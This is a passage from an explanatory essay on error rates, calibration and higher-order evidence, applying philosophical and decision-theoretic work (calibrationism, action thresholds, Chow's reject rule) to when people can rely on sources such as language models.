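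Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, of 95% accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. The doctor can meet it crudely by being wrong about no more than 0.5% of all patients. Even if all her mistakes fall in a subgroup with 10% of patients, she is then wrong about at most 5% of its members. But predictions that are right 99.5% of the time usually have to be much vaguer than those that are right 95% of the time. The main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this crude one. Useful guarantees become possible again if the doctor names a limited collection of subgroups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35.

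Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers yes-or-no questions and methods that give a range for the probability in each new case, such as "between 85% and 95% likely to be right". The ranges must contain the true probability 95% of the time without further assumptions. If every answer from a source has a 90% chance of being right, Barber's formula implies that the ranges must be at least 75 points wide on average, however many answers anyone has checked. If every answer has a 50% chance, the average width must be at least 95 points.

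Two sources of answers can differ in how likely each answer is to be right and still produce the same sort of record, if no question is ever repeated exactly. Suppose every answer from the first source has a 50% chance of being right. The second source has a fixed answer to each question that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and the two kinds are equally common and mixed without any pattern. More data can't show which source a new answer resembles, so any range we give for its chance of being right has to include 0%, 50% and 100%.

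Error rates are still useful, but a figure for a single belief always depends partly on the assumption that similar cases have similar error rates. That assumption is often safe, and statisticians who make it in a precise form can give narrower ranges. But the record alone doesn't establish which similarities matter. A pharmacist might treat two rare antihistamines as similar because the liver breaks them down in the same way, which is a reason drawn from the drugs themselves rather than from the record. The error-rate requirement doesn't demand an argument for the belief, but deciding which record applies to the belief often takes an argument.

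### How many tests a low rate needs

Even with a suitable class, establishing a low error rate takes many tests. Norman, who had checked 300 visions without finding a mistake, could be fairly confident that he was wrong less than 1% of the time. If a source is wrong with probability e on each independent trial, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with a record of no errors, which is roughly 3/n.

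| Trials | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | about 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | about 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | about 0.1% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | about 2.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | about 4.5% |

The last row is the receptionist's record. Her best estimate is still 2%, but she can't rule out an error rate more than twice as high. This hardly matters for greeting callers, though it would if she were using their voices to approve bank transfers.

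A narrower class of questions resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer trials. If 120 of 200 answers about rare drugs were right, the true rate of right answers is probably between 53% and 67%. If only 20 of those questions were about the patient's kind of medicine, and 12 of the answers were right, the rate for that kind could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Collecting 300 trials for every combination of 20 yes-or-no features of a question would take about 315 million trials.

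A clean record is also weaker evidence if someone chose it from many. Suppose 20 sources are each wrong 1% of the time, and a company tests all of them on 300 questions. The chance that a particular source makes no mistakes is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is about 63%. If the company advertises that source's perfect score, a customer who applies the 3/n rule will probably think the source is more accurate than it is.

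### Rational people who are miscalibrated

Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that being right less often than you expect is not enough to show that you were unreasonably sure of yourself, because one can often expect rational people to be miscalibrated. Psychologists often infer unreasonable confidence from tests that ask, for example, which of two American cities has more people. On questions of this kind, 200 people were 75% confident on average, but only 45% of their answers were right.

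In one of Dorst's examples, an urn holds 100 misprinted coins, of which 60 have two heads and 40 have two tails. If someone is about to draw a coin and toss it ten times, you should be 60% confident of heads on each toss. But the tosses will come up either all heads or all tails, so your ten predictions of heads will be either all true or all false. You know before the draw that you will be miscalibrated, but 60% is still the best figure you can give. In another example, Georgie is misinformed but not irrational, because she is wrong about much of geography only as a result of her teacher giving her an outdated textbook.

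The choice of questions can have the same effect. If Georgie looks only at the answers she got wrong, her accuracy is zero, although she was fairly confident of many of them. The same would be true of any rational person who sometimes makes mistakes. The city questions may be a milder case. People who guess between two cities should be right half the time, so a score of 45% suggests that the questions were misleading.

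Suppose you are judging Calvin, who was 80% confident in each of 50 answers. Dorst shows that poor calibration counts against someone's rationality only if two conditions hold.

- Deference: if you learned how confident it was rational for Calvin to be on average, you would adopt that confidence in each of his answers.
- Independence: once you knew that figure, finding out that some of his answers were right would not change your confidence in the others.

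Deference fails for Georgie, because you know that her textbook is outdated and she doesn't, and the urn case violates Independence, because one toss reveals all the others. If both conditions hold, a rational Calvin should get about 80% right. Suppose you start out thinking that the confidence he should have had is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%, and then learn that he got 70% right. The probability that he should have been less than 75% confident rises from 37.5% to 78%. But if you also know that the questions were tricky enough to lower anyone's expected score by 10 points, it falls to 22% instead.

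Someone deciding whether to rely on Georgie has little reason to care whether her mistakes were rational. Dorst agrees that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgements were and how to do better. A driver who knows Georgie's record should bring a map, but he should also ask how its questions were chosen. If a pharmacy keeps only the answers that customers complained about, its file will make a good source look terrible and won't show how often the source is wrong about ordinary questions.

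The urn also shows why the 3/n rule requires independent trials. Ten tosses of a two-headed coin reveal no more than one toss does. Similarly, if a tester asks a language model 300 questions about the same leaflet, and all the answers depend on whether the model has the leaflet right, then 300 correct answers count as much closer to one independent success than to 300.

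## Setting confidence by one's estimated reliability

A person can have both a supporting argument and an estimate of how often her arguments of that kind are wrong. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, discusses a case invented by Adam Elga in which the two conflict. A pilot flying to Hawaii realises that she may be short of fuel. Her instruments show everything she needs to know, and she works out that the fuel will last. Ground control then warns her that at her altitude she is at great risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, often without the sufferer noticing. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at that altitude get it right only half the time.

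Suppose she has calculated correctly. Under the argument requirement, she can keep her belief, because she has an excellent argument for it. Many philosophers think she should still be only 50% confident, and at that level she should obviously land.

The oxygen warning is higher-order evidence, and it gives only the pilot a reason to doubt that the fuel will last. A fuel leak would give that reason to everyone who knew about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that someone on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings could stay confident, so if she has time, she should radio the readings down.

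### Calibrationism

Calibrationism is the view that a person's credence should match her expected reliability. Schoenfield builds it from two principles.

- Bridge: if you should expect your judgement on a question to be right with probability r, then r is the credence you should have.
- Independence: you must estimate r without relying on the reasoning that is in doubt.

If ground control had said 60% instead of 50%, the pilot's credence should be 0.6. The second principle deals with a cocky pilot who accepts the 50% figure but then makes an argument that a pilot who had miscalculated could also make: "I have worked out that there is enough fuel, and that is also what I judged, so this must be one of the times when I got it right."

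Calibrationism is about belief and the error-rate requirement is about action, but both give the error rate priority over the argument. Opponents such as Thomas Kelly have held that the pilot should be as confident as her instruments warrant, since the warning changes neither the fuel nor the arithmetic. The warning does leave both unchanged, but she can use the readings only by reasoning about them. If 100 pilots reached her answer and flew on, and half of such answers were wrong, about 50 would run out of fuel.

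### Thermometers and base rates

White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own faculties as they treat instruments. In Schoenfield's version, if a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees and you have no other evidence, you should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees. It would be absurd to infer from the reading that it is 53 degrees and then conclude that the thermometer must be right this time, and the cocky pilot makes the same mistake.

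Usually, though, people do have other evidence. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that calibrationism rests on the fallacy of ignoring base rates. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives the formula for an instrument that has two possible readings and is equally reliable whichever is true. If your credence was c and the instrument's reliability is r, your credence after a favourable reading should be

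c × r / (c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r))

If r is 0.5, this equals c. A useless instrument therefore leaves your confidence unchanged, whether or not it started at 0.5.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 flights like the pilot's have enough fuel, and her calculations are right 60% of the time whether or not there is enough. She will calculate that she has enough on 540 of those 900 flights and on 40 of the 100 that don't have enough. When she gets that answer, she should be 540/580 ≈ 93% confident that she has enough fuel, not 60%.

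A calibrationist can avoid the fallacy by asking how often people who reach this answer are right, instead of how often their calculations are right overall. The patient who asked about two medicines should be equally careful. If 90% of drug combinations were safe, a source that always answered "safe" would be right 90% of the time, but she would learn nothing about her own pills from its answers.

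### Correcting confidence from a record

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, makes the correction depend on how confident the person was. An eyewitness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Roush's rule has you treat your own figures much as Foster and Hart's listener treats a forecaster's. If you believe that a claim has probability z when your credence in it is n, you should move from n to z. In symbols,

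P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z

where P stands for your credences and PR for objective probabilities. Roush derives the rule from a widely accepted principle, that your credence in a claim should equal what you take its objective probability to be.

Suppose the pilot once practised fuel calculations in a low-oxygen chamber, with these (invented) results.

| Her confidence | Calculations | Right | Corrected confidence |
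|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 55% | 50 | 32 | 64% |

If she is 95% confident, she should lower it to 70%, but if she is 55% confident, she should raise it to 64%. Her reasoning still matters because it determines which row applies. The record also accounts for base rates, provided the practice problems resembled real flights.

### Schoenfield's dilemma

Calibrationism is a view about how confident people should be, and its two versions differ on what they should be confident in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz. Anton and Ana have the same evidence, which supports a claim. Anton concludes that the claim is true, and Ana concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time.

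On the judgement version, each person should be 60% confident in their own conclusion. Sliwa and Horowitz think it is wrong to treat good and bad reasoning alike, and prefer the evidence version. On that version, both people should be 60% confident in the claim, because the evidence supports it. Schoenfield argues that neither version works.

1. Suppose that someone judges a claim to be true, is highly confident of it and obeys the judgement version. She must then expect her judgement to be highly reliable, or her confidence would break the rule.
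2. If she expects this, the judgement version says that it is rational for her to be highly confident.
3. So anyone who is highly confident and obeys the rule is rational, however badly she reasoned.

In one of Schoenfield's examples, someone has an excellent record with simple problems about coins. She sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and concludes that the next toss will be tails. On the judgement version, she is rational to be confident in that conclusion.

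Defenders could reject step 1 by saying that people have no estimate of their reliability until they think about it. But then someone with a terrible record could stay confident by never thinking about it. Defenders could instead limit step 2 to people with positive evidence of their own reliability, but the woman with the coin has plenty of that evidence.

They could also say that obeying the rule is necessary but not sufficient for being rational. Then there may be nothing rational for her to believe, because confidence in tails goes against the evidence and any other credence breaks the rule. Schoenfield shows how the pilot could then reason if her evidence settles the question: "It is rational for me to lower my confidence and turn back only if I calculated correctly. So if it is rational to turn back, I have enough fuel to go on."

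The evidence version also has odd results. Suppose a parent is 80% confident that her child will win a dance competition, then learns that she always overrates her children's chances by 20 points. She can infer that the evidence supports 60%. But under a rule in the spirit of the evidence version, she should subtract 20 points from that 60%, leaving 40%. The thermometer comparison doesn't support this version, because people put their confidence in a thermometer's reading, not in whatever the temperature really is. Ana also can't follow the evidence version, because she would have to know which conclusion the evidence supports, and that is what she got wrong.

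Schoenfield tentatively suggests keeping the judgement version as a rule for reasoning but no longer treating it as a theory of what the evidence supports. A pilot who is about to act needs to know what to do with the answer she has reached, and she can use the rule for that. The rule would still mislead the woman with the coin, but if she had kept a narrower record, covering only her predictions that a long run was about to end, she would know how poor they were.

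### Replies to the dilemma

Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, accepts that obeying the rule isn't enough. In his example, a perfectly reliable source tells Carmen that Karla went to a party if and only if Kayla didn't, and that either Kayla went or the twins Layla and Lola both did. Carmen correctly concludes that if Layla stayed away, so did Karla. Then she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get 20% of such puzzles wrong. When she took it before, she also got 20% wrong, while feeling perfectly clear-headed. Christensen thinks her credence in her conclusion should drop to about 0.8, even though she has a valid proof.

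Dan has taken the same drug, gets the puzzle wrong and ends up 80% confident of the opposite answer. Christensen says that Dan has correctly treated himself as a thermometer but has failed to be a good one. Christensen's preferred rule therefore starts from the credence the evidence actually supports and adjusts it for how reliable the person should expect to be.

This is close to the evidence version, and Christensen accepts its strangest consequence. Suppose Elena knows she has taken a stronger drug, which nearly always makes people believe the opposite of what the premises support. Carmen's conclusion seems to her to follow, so she should be confident that it doesn't follow and that it is false. But if the premises did count against the conclusion, Christensen's rule would require her to reverse that verdict too and believe the conclusion. She must therefore think that her own belief is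 irrational, although probably accurate. Philosophers call this state epistemic akrasia, and most consider it a fault. Christensen thinks it is right for Elena, who has to choose between a belief that is probably accurate and one that is probably rational. If she were going to bet on who was at the party, she would want the one that is probably accurate.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a further problem. Before take-off, the pilot would have said that certain readings make it very likely that the fuel will last, whether or not she is short of oxygen when she sees them, because the state of her brain doesn't affect the fuel. By the standard rules for learning from evidence, she should still hold that view in the air.

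Schoenfield argues that treating her reasoning as an instrument doesn't solve this, because the account contradicts itself. On this account, she starts out undecided about what the readings support, her calculation makes her confident that they support "enough", and the warning cancels the calculation's effect. But if it is rational to be undecided given the readings alone, then the readings alone support neither answer, whereas the calculation was supposed to show that they support "enough".

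Schoenfield suggests that the pilot is instead uncertain about what she would conclude on careful reflection. She normally treats her reflective opinion as an expert's, but she stops doing so when she learns that she has been reflecting without enough oxygen. This is only a sketch, but it has the practical advantage that researchers can count how often pilots' considered answers are right, whereas nobody has a list of perfectly rational answers to compare them with.

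In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel proposes that evidence of a possible mistake reopens the question. Suppose Claire and Mallory split a lunch bill, and Claire calculates that each owes $25 while Mallory gets $27. Claire is right, but neither should treat the matter as settled. They can hold their answers provisionally while they redo the sum. This is sensible for a lunch bill, and the pilot should also recheck her figures if she can get more oxygen first. But if she has to decide at once, she needs to know how much to trust her provisional answer.

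### An error rate for the error rate

The most serious objection to the error-rate requirement is that an estimated error rate is itself a belief. For example, the receptionist who recognises callers believes that she is wrong 2% of the time.

1. She may act on her belief that Mr Okafor is calling only if she has an estimate of how likely it is to be false.
2. The estimate is also a belief, and she relies on it when she acts.
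3. So she needs an estimate of how likely the first estimate is to be wrong, and then an estimate for that one.
4. The series goes on for ever, comes back to an estimate already in it, or stops at one that has no estimate behind it.

The regress of arguments has the same form, but stopping early is less of a problem with error rates. A chain of arguments that ends in a hunch supports nothing, whereas doubt about an error rate may only change the number. If the receptionist thinks her rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the chance that she is wrong about the next caller is 6%, and she can use that figure to decide what to do.

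Having someone else keep score prevents the series from coming back to her own judgement. Callers give their names, and a colleague marks each of her guesses right or wrong. His mistakes needn't ruin the record. If he marks 1% of calls wrongly at random and her true error rate is 2%, her recorded error rate will be about 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3%. But the series doesn't end, because she now needs to know how careful the colleague is.

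The series would also do little harm if each further estimate changed the first one less. David Hume argued in 1739 that repeated doubts about one's own judgement would eventually destroy all confidence. If each doubt took away a twentieth of what was left, 14 of them would remove more than half. But a doubt needn't remove a fixed share of confidence. Suppose the receptionist initially considers every error rate equally likely. Four mistakes in 200 calls then give a probability of (4 + 1)/(200 + 2) ≈ 2.5% that she is wrong about the next one. She adds a 5% chance that the log is so careless that her real rate is 10%, which brings the figure to 2.9%. Then she wonders whether that 5% should have been 10%, and if she considers the two equally likely, she gets 3.0%. The changes may not keep shrinking, though, because she could still discover that the colleague had made up the log.

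Roush gives a different reason to stop. The pilot who corrected herself from 95% to 70% might then look at the 70% row of her table, go down to 60%, and keep going. But that row covers calculations she was 70% confident in at the start. To correct herself again, she needs a record of answers she already corrected from 95% to 70%. She may have 20 of those, and she probably has none for a third correction. Roush thinks people should stop when they run out of evidence about themselves, often after the first correction. This is good advice for chronic self-doubters, but running out of evidence doesn't show that the last estimate was accurate.

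The remaining option is to trust some things without estimating their reliability, such as the receptionist's ability to read the log. Schoenfield mentions that some philosophers, including Crispin Wright and Roger White, think people are entitled by default to believe that they are reliable. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield holds that some inferences are not open to the pilot's kind of doubt, so people needn't treat all their reasoning as an instrument to be checked.

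Only this third answer ends the series, and it means that the error-rate requirement has exceptions, as the argument requirement does. The patient's trust in the language model isn't one of them, because she can check the model by asking a pharmacist, whereas she can't check anything without relying on her eyes, her memory and some simple reasoning. Evidence can also override default trust. The pilot would normally trust her arithmetic without any record of its accuracy, but she shouldn't after ground control's warning. The error-rate requirement is therefore most defensible for sources that people can test by some other means.

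### Sources that certify themselves

In philosophy, bootstrapping means using a source to show that the same source is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He checks each of his diagnoses by asking himself how confident he is in it, finds that they all pass, and concludes from this that he is reliable.

Checking a source only against itself gives no evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a driver looks at her fuel gauge 50 times, and each time she notes that it reads half full, concludes that the tank is half full, and counts the gauge as right. She would have the same record of 50 successes and no failures if the gauge were stuck, so the record gives her no reason to think it works. The clairvoyant Norman's 50 successes did give him some evidence, because he checked his visions in a newspaper, which could have shown him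 to be wrong.

The evidence version of calibrationism blocks the doctor's argument because he has to allow for his unreliability in every diagnosis, so he can never count them all as successes. According to the encyclopedia, it is less clear whether it also blocks the argument for someone who begins with no evidence about his reliability. The stuck gauge comparison does apply to him, because he would have got a perfect record however unreliable he was.

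A source's consistency is not a track record of accuracy either. If the patient asks the language model her question ten times and gets ten identical answers, she has learned that it is consistent, but it could be repeating the same mistake.

A source's consistency can be useful evidence once someone has checked how often it repeats right and wrong answers. Suppose a source is right on 90% of questions, and outside checks show that it repeats 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones when people ask again. A repeated answer is then right with probability 0.855/(0.855 + 0.05) ≈ 94%. If the source repeated its wrong answers as often as its right ones, the probability would stay at 90%. The patient can't tell which case applies by asking the model more often.

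### Too many probabilities to keep

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* that people can't reason mainly with probabilities. To be ready to update a degree of belief in the standard way, a person needs to know how probable each possible combination of evidence would make the claim. Ten pieces of evidence, each of which may be true or false, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. Nobody could store so many figures for one belief, let alone for all of them. Harman concluded that people mostly have to accept or reject claims outright.

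Meeting the error-rate requirement takes much less, because people can keep one rate for each kind of belief. The receptionist's 2% applies to every call she takes, just as Feldman's knowledge that he was generally right about prominent politicians applied to more than one governor. A pharmacist who answers 10,000 questions a year could write her error rates for a dozen kinds of question on a card. The kinds have to be fairly broad, because estimating a separate rate for every sort of patient and medicine would take far too many trials.

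Even so, people don't check a record before sitting on a chair. They have sat on thousands of chairs and know that they hardly ever collapse, so it would be silly to demand a more exact figure. When an exact figure matters, someone else can often keep track of it. The pilot in Elga's case didn't need a record of her own mistakes at high altitude, because ground control could tell her how often other pilots had been wrong.

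## When an error rate is low enough to act on

An error rate of 2% is low enough for greeting callers by name, but not for deciding whether there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The highest acceptable error rate depends on what a person gains by acting on a true belief and loses by acting on a false one.

### The action threshold

Let B be the benefit of acting if the belief is true and H the harm of acting if it is false, and count not acting as zero. If the belief is false with probability e, then acting is worth, on average,

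(1 − e)B − eH

Acting on a belief has a positive expected value when the error rate e is less than B/(B + H), where B is the benefit if the belief is right and H is the harm if it is wrong. If B is 1 and H is 19, e must be below 1/20, or 5%. If B is 1 and H is 199, e must be below 0.5%.

Suppose the patient counts one night's relief from her symptoms as 1. If taking the two medicines after a wrong reply would leave her sick and dizzy for days, she might put H at 19. The model in the earlier example was wrong about 2.5% of the time on common drugs and 40% on rare ones. If those rates also hold for replies that say "safe", she could act on a reply about common drugs but not on one about rare drugs. If she puts H at 199, she shouldn't act on either. H is an average, so it would also be 199 if an unsafe combination put one person in ten in hospital, which she counts as 1,990, and did nothing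 to the other nine.

Doctors know this rule from work that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. As *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it, a doctor who can do no more tests should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. Both compare acting with not acting, so setting the value of not acting to zero doesn't assume that nothing happens to people who don't act.

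The resulting limits vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on a lung. A doctor can therefore be right to treat a feverish traveller for malaria even though the diagnosis may well be wrong.

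Doctors don't use the model much, partly because its thresholds often look implausible beside what they do in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues think one reason is double counting. For a patient who has already had a blood clot, the "disease" to prevent is another clot, so its probability shouldn't count both as the chance of disease and as the harm of leaving the disease untreated. In such cases they compare the risk of another clot directly with the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots that treatment prevents. If a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%, or above 1.25% for a patient who considers a bleed half as bad as a clot.

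*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that there is no agreed way to find the right values. Rough values are often enough. If the patient can say only that H is between 100 and 400, her limit is between about 0.25% and 1%, and a source that is wrong 40% of the time is far above that limit.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 Chow derived an equivalent rule for machines that sort things into classes and may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rule with a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, where d is less than 0.5. The machine should answer only if the chance that its best answer is wrong is below d.

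We can get from this to the patient's rule by comparing each outcome with acting on a true belief. Not acting is worse for her by B, and acting on a false belief is worse by B + H. If we rescale these losses so that acting on a false belief is a loss of 1, not acting is a loss of B/(B + H), which is both d and her limit.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the machine doesn't need the exact probability. If d is 0.2, it should answer once the probability is known to be above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. The error-rate requirement, if read strictly, is therefore stronger than a single decision needs. Someone whose limit is 5% only has to know that the rate is below 5%. By the 3/n rule, about 60 independent tests without a mistake would show this, while a limit of 0.5% would take about 600. Exact figures are more useful to people who publish error rates, because their readers have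 different limits.

Chow's rule requires someone to put a number on how bad it is to decline a question, which can be hard. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses an alternative in which the user sets a target error rate, and the machine answers as many questions as it can without exceeding it. This is easier to explain to a hospital board, but it can allow answers that Chow's rule would not. Suppose the target is 1%, and the machine answers 800 easy questions with a 0.5% error rate, making 4 expected mistakes. It could also answer 44 hard questions with a 10% error rate, adding 4.4 expected mistakes, and stay just under 1% overall. A patient who asks one of the hard questions would have a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer.

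Language models could in principle apply the rule themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose λ points. This is the patient's problem with B = 1 and H = λ, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 100, the threshold is about 99%. The models almost never declined, however high the penalty.

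Wang and colleagues also applied the rule themselves, using the confidence that each model stated. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models in their main comparison. But the rule can't make up for stated confidence that is too high, and all ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

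The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and training can change this behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with the same three-part scoring learned to decline when appropriate. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adjust to any penalty. That is a drawback for a service with many users, because someone doing a pub quiz and someone about to take a pill may type the same question.

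### Paying for a check

The limit B/(B + H) assumes that the patient must decide whether to take the pill without checking further, but she can also phone a pharmacist. Suppose the pharmacist is always right and the call takes time and effort she values at c. If she calls and takes the pill only when it is safe, she gets (1 − e)B − c on average. Calling is her best option when c is less than both eH, the expected harm from taking the pill unchecked, and (1 − e)B, the expected benefit she would miss by not taking it.

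With B = 1, H = 19 and a phone call that costs 0.05, her options are worth the following.

| Chance that the reply is wrong | Act unchecked | Check first | Don't act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | Act |
| 2.5% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0 | Check |
| 40% | −7.00 | 0.55 | 0 | Check |
| 97% | −18.40 | −0.02 | 0 | Don't act |

Her 2.5% chance of error is below her 5% limit, but she should still call, because the call is a much smaller burden than the harm it can be expected to prevent. When checking is this easy, she should act without it only if the chance of error is below c/H, or about 0.26%. A person who can phone therefore needs a much lower error rate to act without checking than a person who can't.

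In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) find the same structure for people who use language models. A quick automatic check, such as asking the model again and comparing its answers, gives each answer a score. If the scores are calibrated, the best policy is to accept answers above an upper cut-off, reject those below a lower one and properly inspect those in between.

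Kiyani and colleagues also show that users need fewer checks if the scores separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose a pharmacy uses the model from the drug example for 800 questions about common drugs and 200 about rare ones, with B = 1, H = 9 and a loss of 0.5 for each check. If the staff know only that 90% of the answers are right, acting and not acting both have an expected loss of 0.9 per question compared with knowing the truth, so they should check all 1,000 answers, for a total loss of 500. If they know the error rate for each group, they can act on the common-drug answers unchecked, with an expected loss of 0.025 × 9 = 0.225 each, and check only the rare-drug answers. The total expected loss is then 180 + 100 = 280.

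Real checks are sometimes wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer allowed for imperfect tests by replacing their single threshold with two and testing only when the probability falls between them. Suppose the first reply has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the patient consults a second source that endorses 95% of right replies and 30% of wrong ones. If it endorses the reply she got, the chance that the reply is wrong falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.855) ≈ 3.4%. That is low enough to act on if her limit is 5%. If her limit is 0.5%, she shouldn't take the pill whether or not the second source endorses the reply, so she has no reason to consult it, even if it is free.

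A second language model may be a poorer check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the more they tended to agree on their mistakes. If the patient's second source endorsed 70% of wrong replies instead of 30%, a reply it endorsed would still have a 7.6% chance of being wrong, above her 5% limit.

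Some measures exaggerate how much models depend on each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. But two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without having anything else in common, because each error is the difference between the forecast and the same outcome. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together only because some questions are hard. This helps explain why models agree, but it doesn't help a patient who can't tell whether her question is a hard one. A pharmacist with an interaction database is the better check for her, because the database is less likely to repeat the model's mistake.

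### Sources that are often wrong

A source can be wrong half the time and still be worth using. One forum user setting up a recording studio asked language models how to change camera settings and use the recording software. The user guessed that the answers contained made-up information about 50% of the time, often menus that didn't exist, but still found the models much more effective than a search engine.

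Suppose each suggestion takes 2 minutes to try and half of the suggestions work. On average, the user needs two attempts, which take 4 minutes. If searching the manual takes 15 minutes, the model is the better choice. A suggestion that works saves perhaps 10 minutes and one that doesn't wastes 2, so a suggestion is worth trying if the error rate is below 10/12, or about 83%.

This works because a missing menu is obvious at once and does no damage. The same user asked what bit rates to choose for video and audio, and a poor choice may not show until someone plays back the interview. Another participant in the discussion had asked models about reproductive biology and got misleading summaries that seemed satisfactory. The error rate may have been similar, but this participant had no camera screen to reveal the errors.

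The number of errors a person notices in time can matter more than the total number of errors. Suppose a right answer has a benefit of 1, and an error does 0.1 of harm if the person notices it in time and 100 if not.

| Share of errors noticed in time | Average harm per error | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% |
| 90% | 10.09 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.20 | 83% |

Even someone who catches nine errors in ten can accept an error rate of at most 9%, because the one they miss does so much harm. A programmer who runs a model's code through good tests may be in the bottom row. The patient is in the top row, since she would discover the mistake by becoming ill.

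### Many steps

An error rate low enough for one step may be too high for twenty. If each step goes wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, all twenty succeed with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. A 95% chance of completing all twenty would require an error rate of about 0.26% per step.

According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Yann LeCun used this argument in 2023 against language models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token is wrong with probability e, then n tokens are all right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which becomes tiny in a long text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that tokens are not equally important and that errors don't accumulate so uniformly.

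Errors in real tasks are often far from independent. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of requests to other software, such as renewing an expired password and then fetching a reading. They measured how often models completed each subtask on its own and multiplied the rates. For chains of 20 subtasks, this predicted that 41.4% of attempts would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap comes from the marking, which didn't require a model to get every intermediate result in a chain right. Wan and colleagues also think a model that copes with the early parts of a job tends to cope with the later ones.

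This can happen when errors are clustered. Suppose nine sets of instructions in ten are perfect, and every step in the tenth has a 20% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 2% per step, but about 90% of people who follow twenty steps will encounter no errors. At that average rate, the chance of getting through all twenty steps without an error can range from 60%, if no set contains more than one error, to 98%, if every set that contains an error is wrong at every step.

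Early mistakes can also cause later ones. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) reports that models fixed 58.9% of 304 software problems when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers read failed attempts at three kinds of task and estimated that 20% to 48% involved earlier errors leading to later ones, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

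If the only effect of an error is to cause further errors, the chance of a perfect run stays the same, because the first error has already spoiled it, but bad runs get worse. Someone assembling a wardrobe should therefore check the frame before attaching the doors, even if the instructions are usually right. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that multiplying independent error rates is a useful starting assumption but not an established law.

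### One answer for many people

Suppose a thousand people each act on an answer with a 3% chance of being wrong. If each person relies on a different answer and the errors are independent, about 30 will be wrong, and the number will nearly always be between 15 and 45. If they all rely on the same answer, there is a 97% chance that nobody is wrong and a 3% chance that everybody is.

The expected number of mistakes is 30 in both cases, so each person's threshold for acting is the same. But the difference matters to those who deal with the consequences. For example, a hospital can treat 30 poisoned patients over a year more easily than 1,000 in a weekend. When mistakes are independent, a few people fall ill while most are fine, which also gives early warning. When everyone relies on a shared answer, the fact that 999 people took one combination safely is little evidence about whether the next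 combination is safe.

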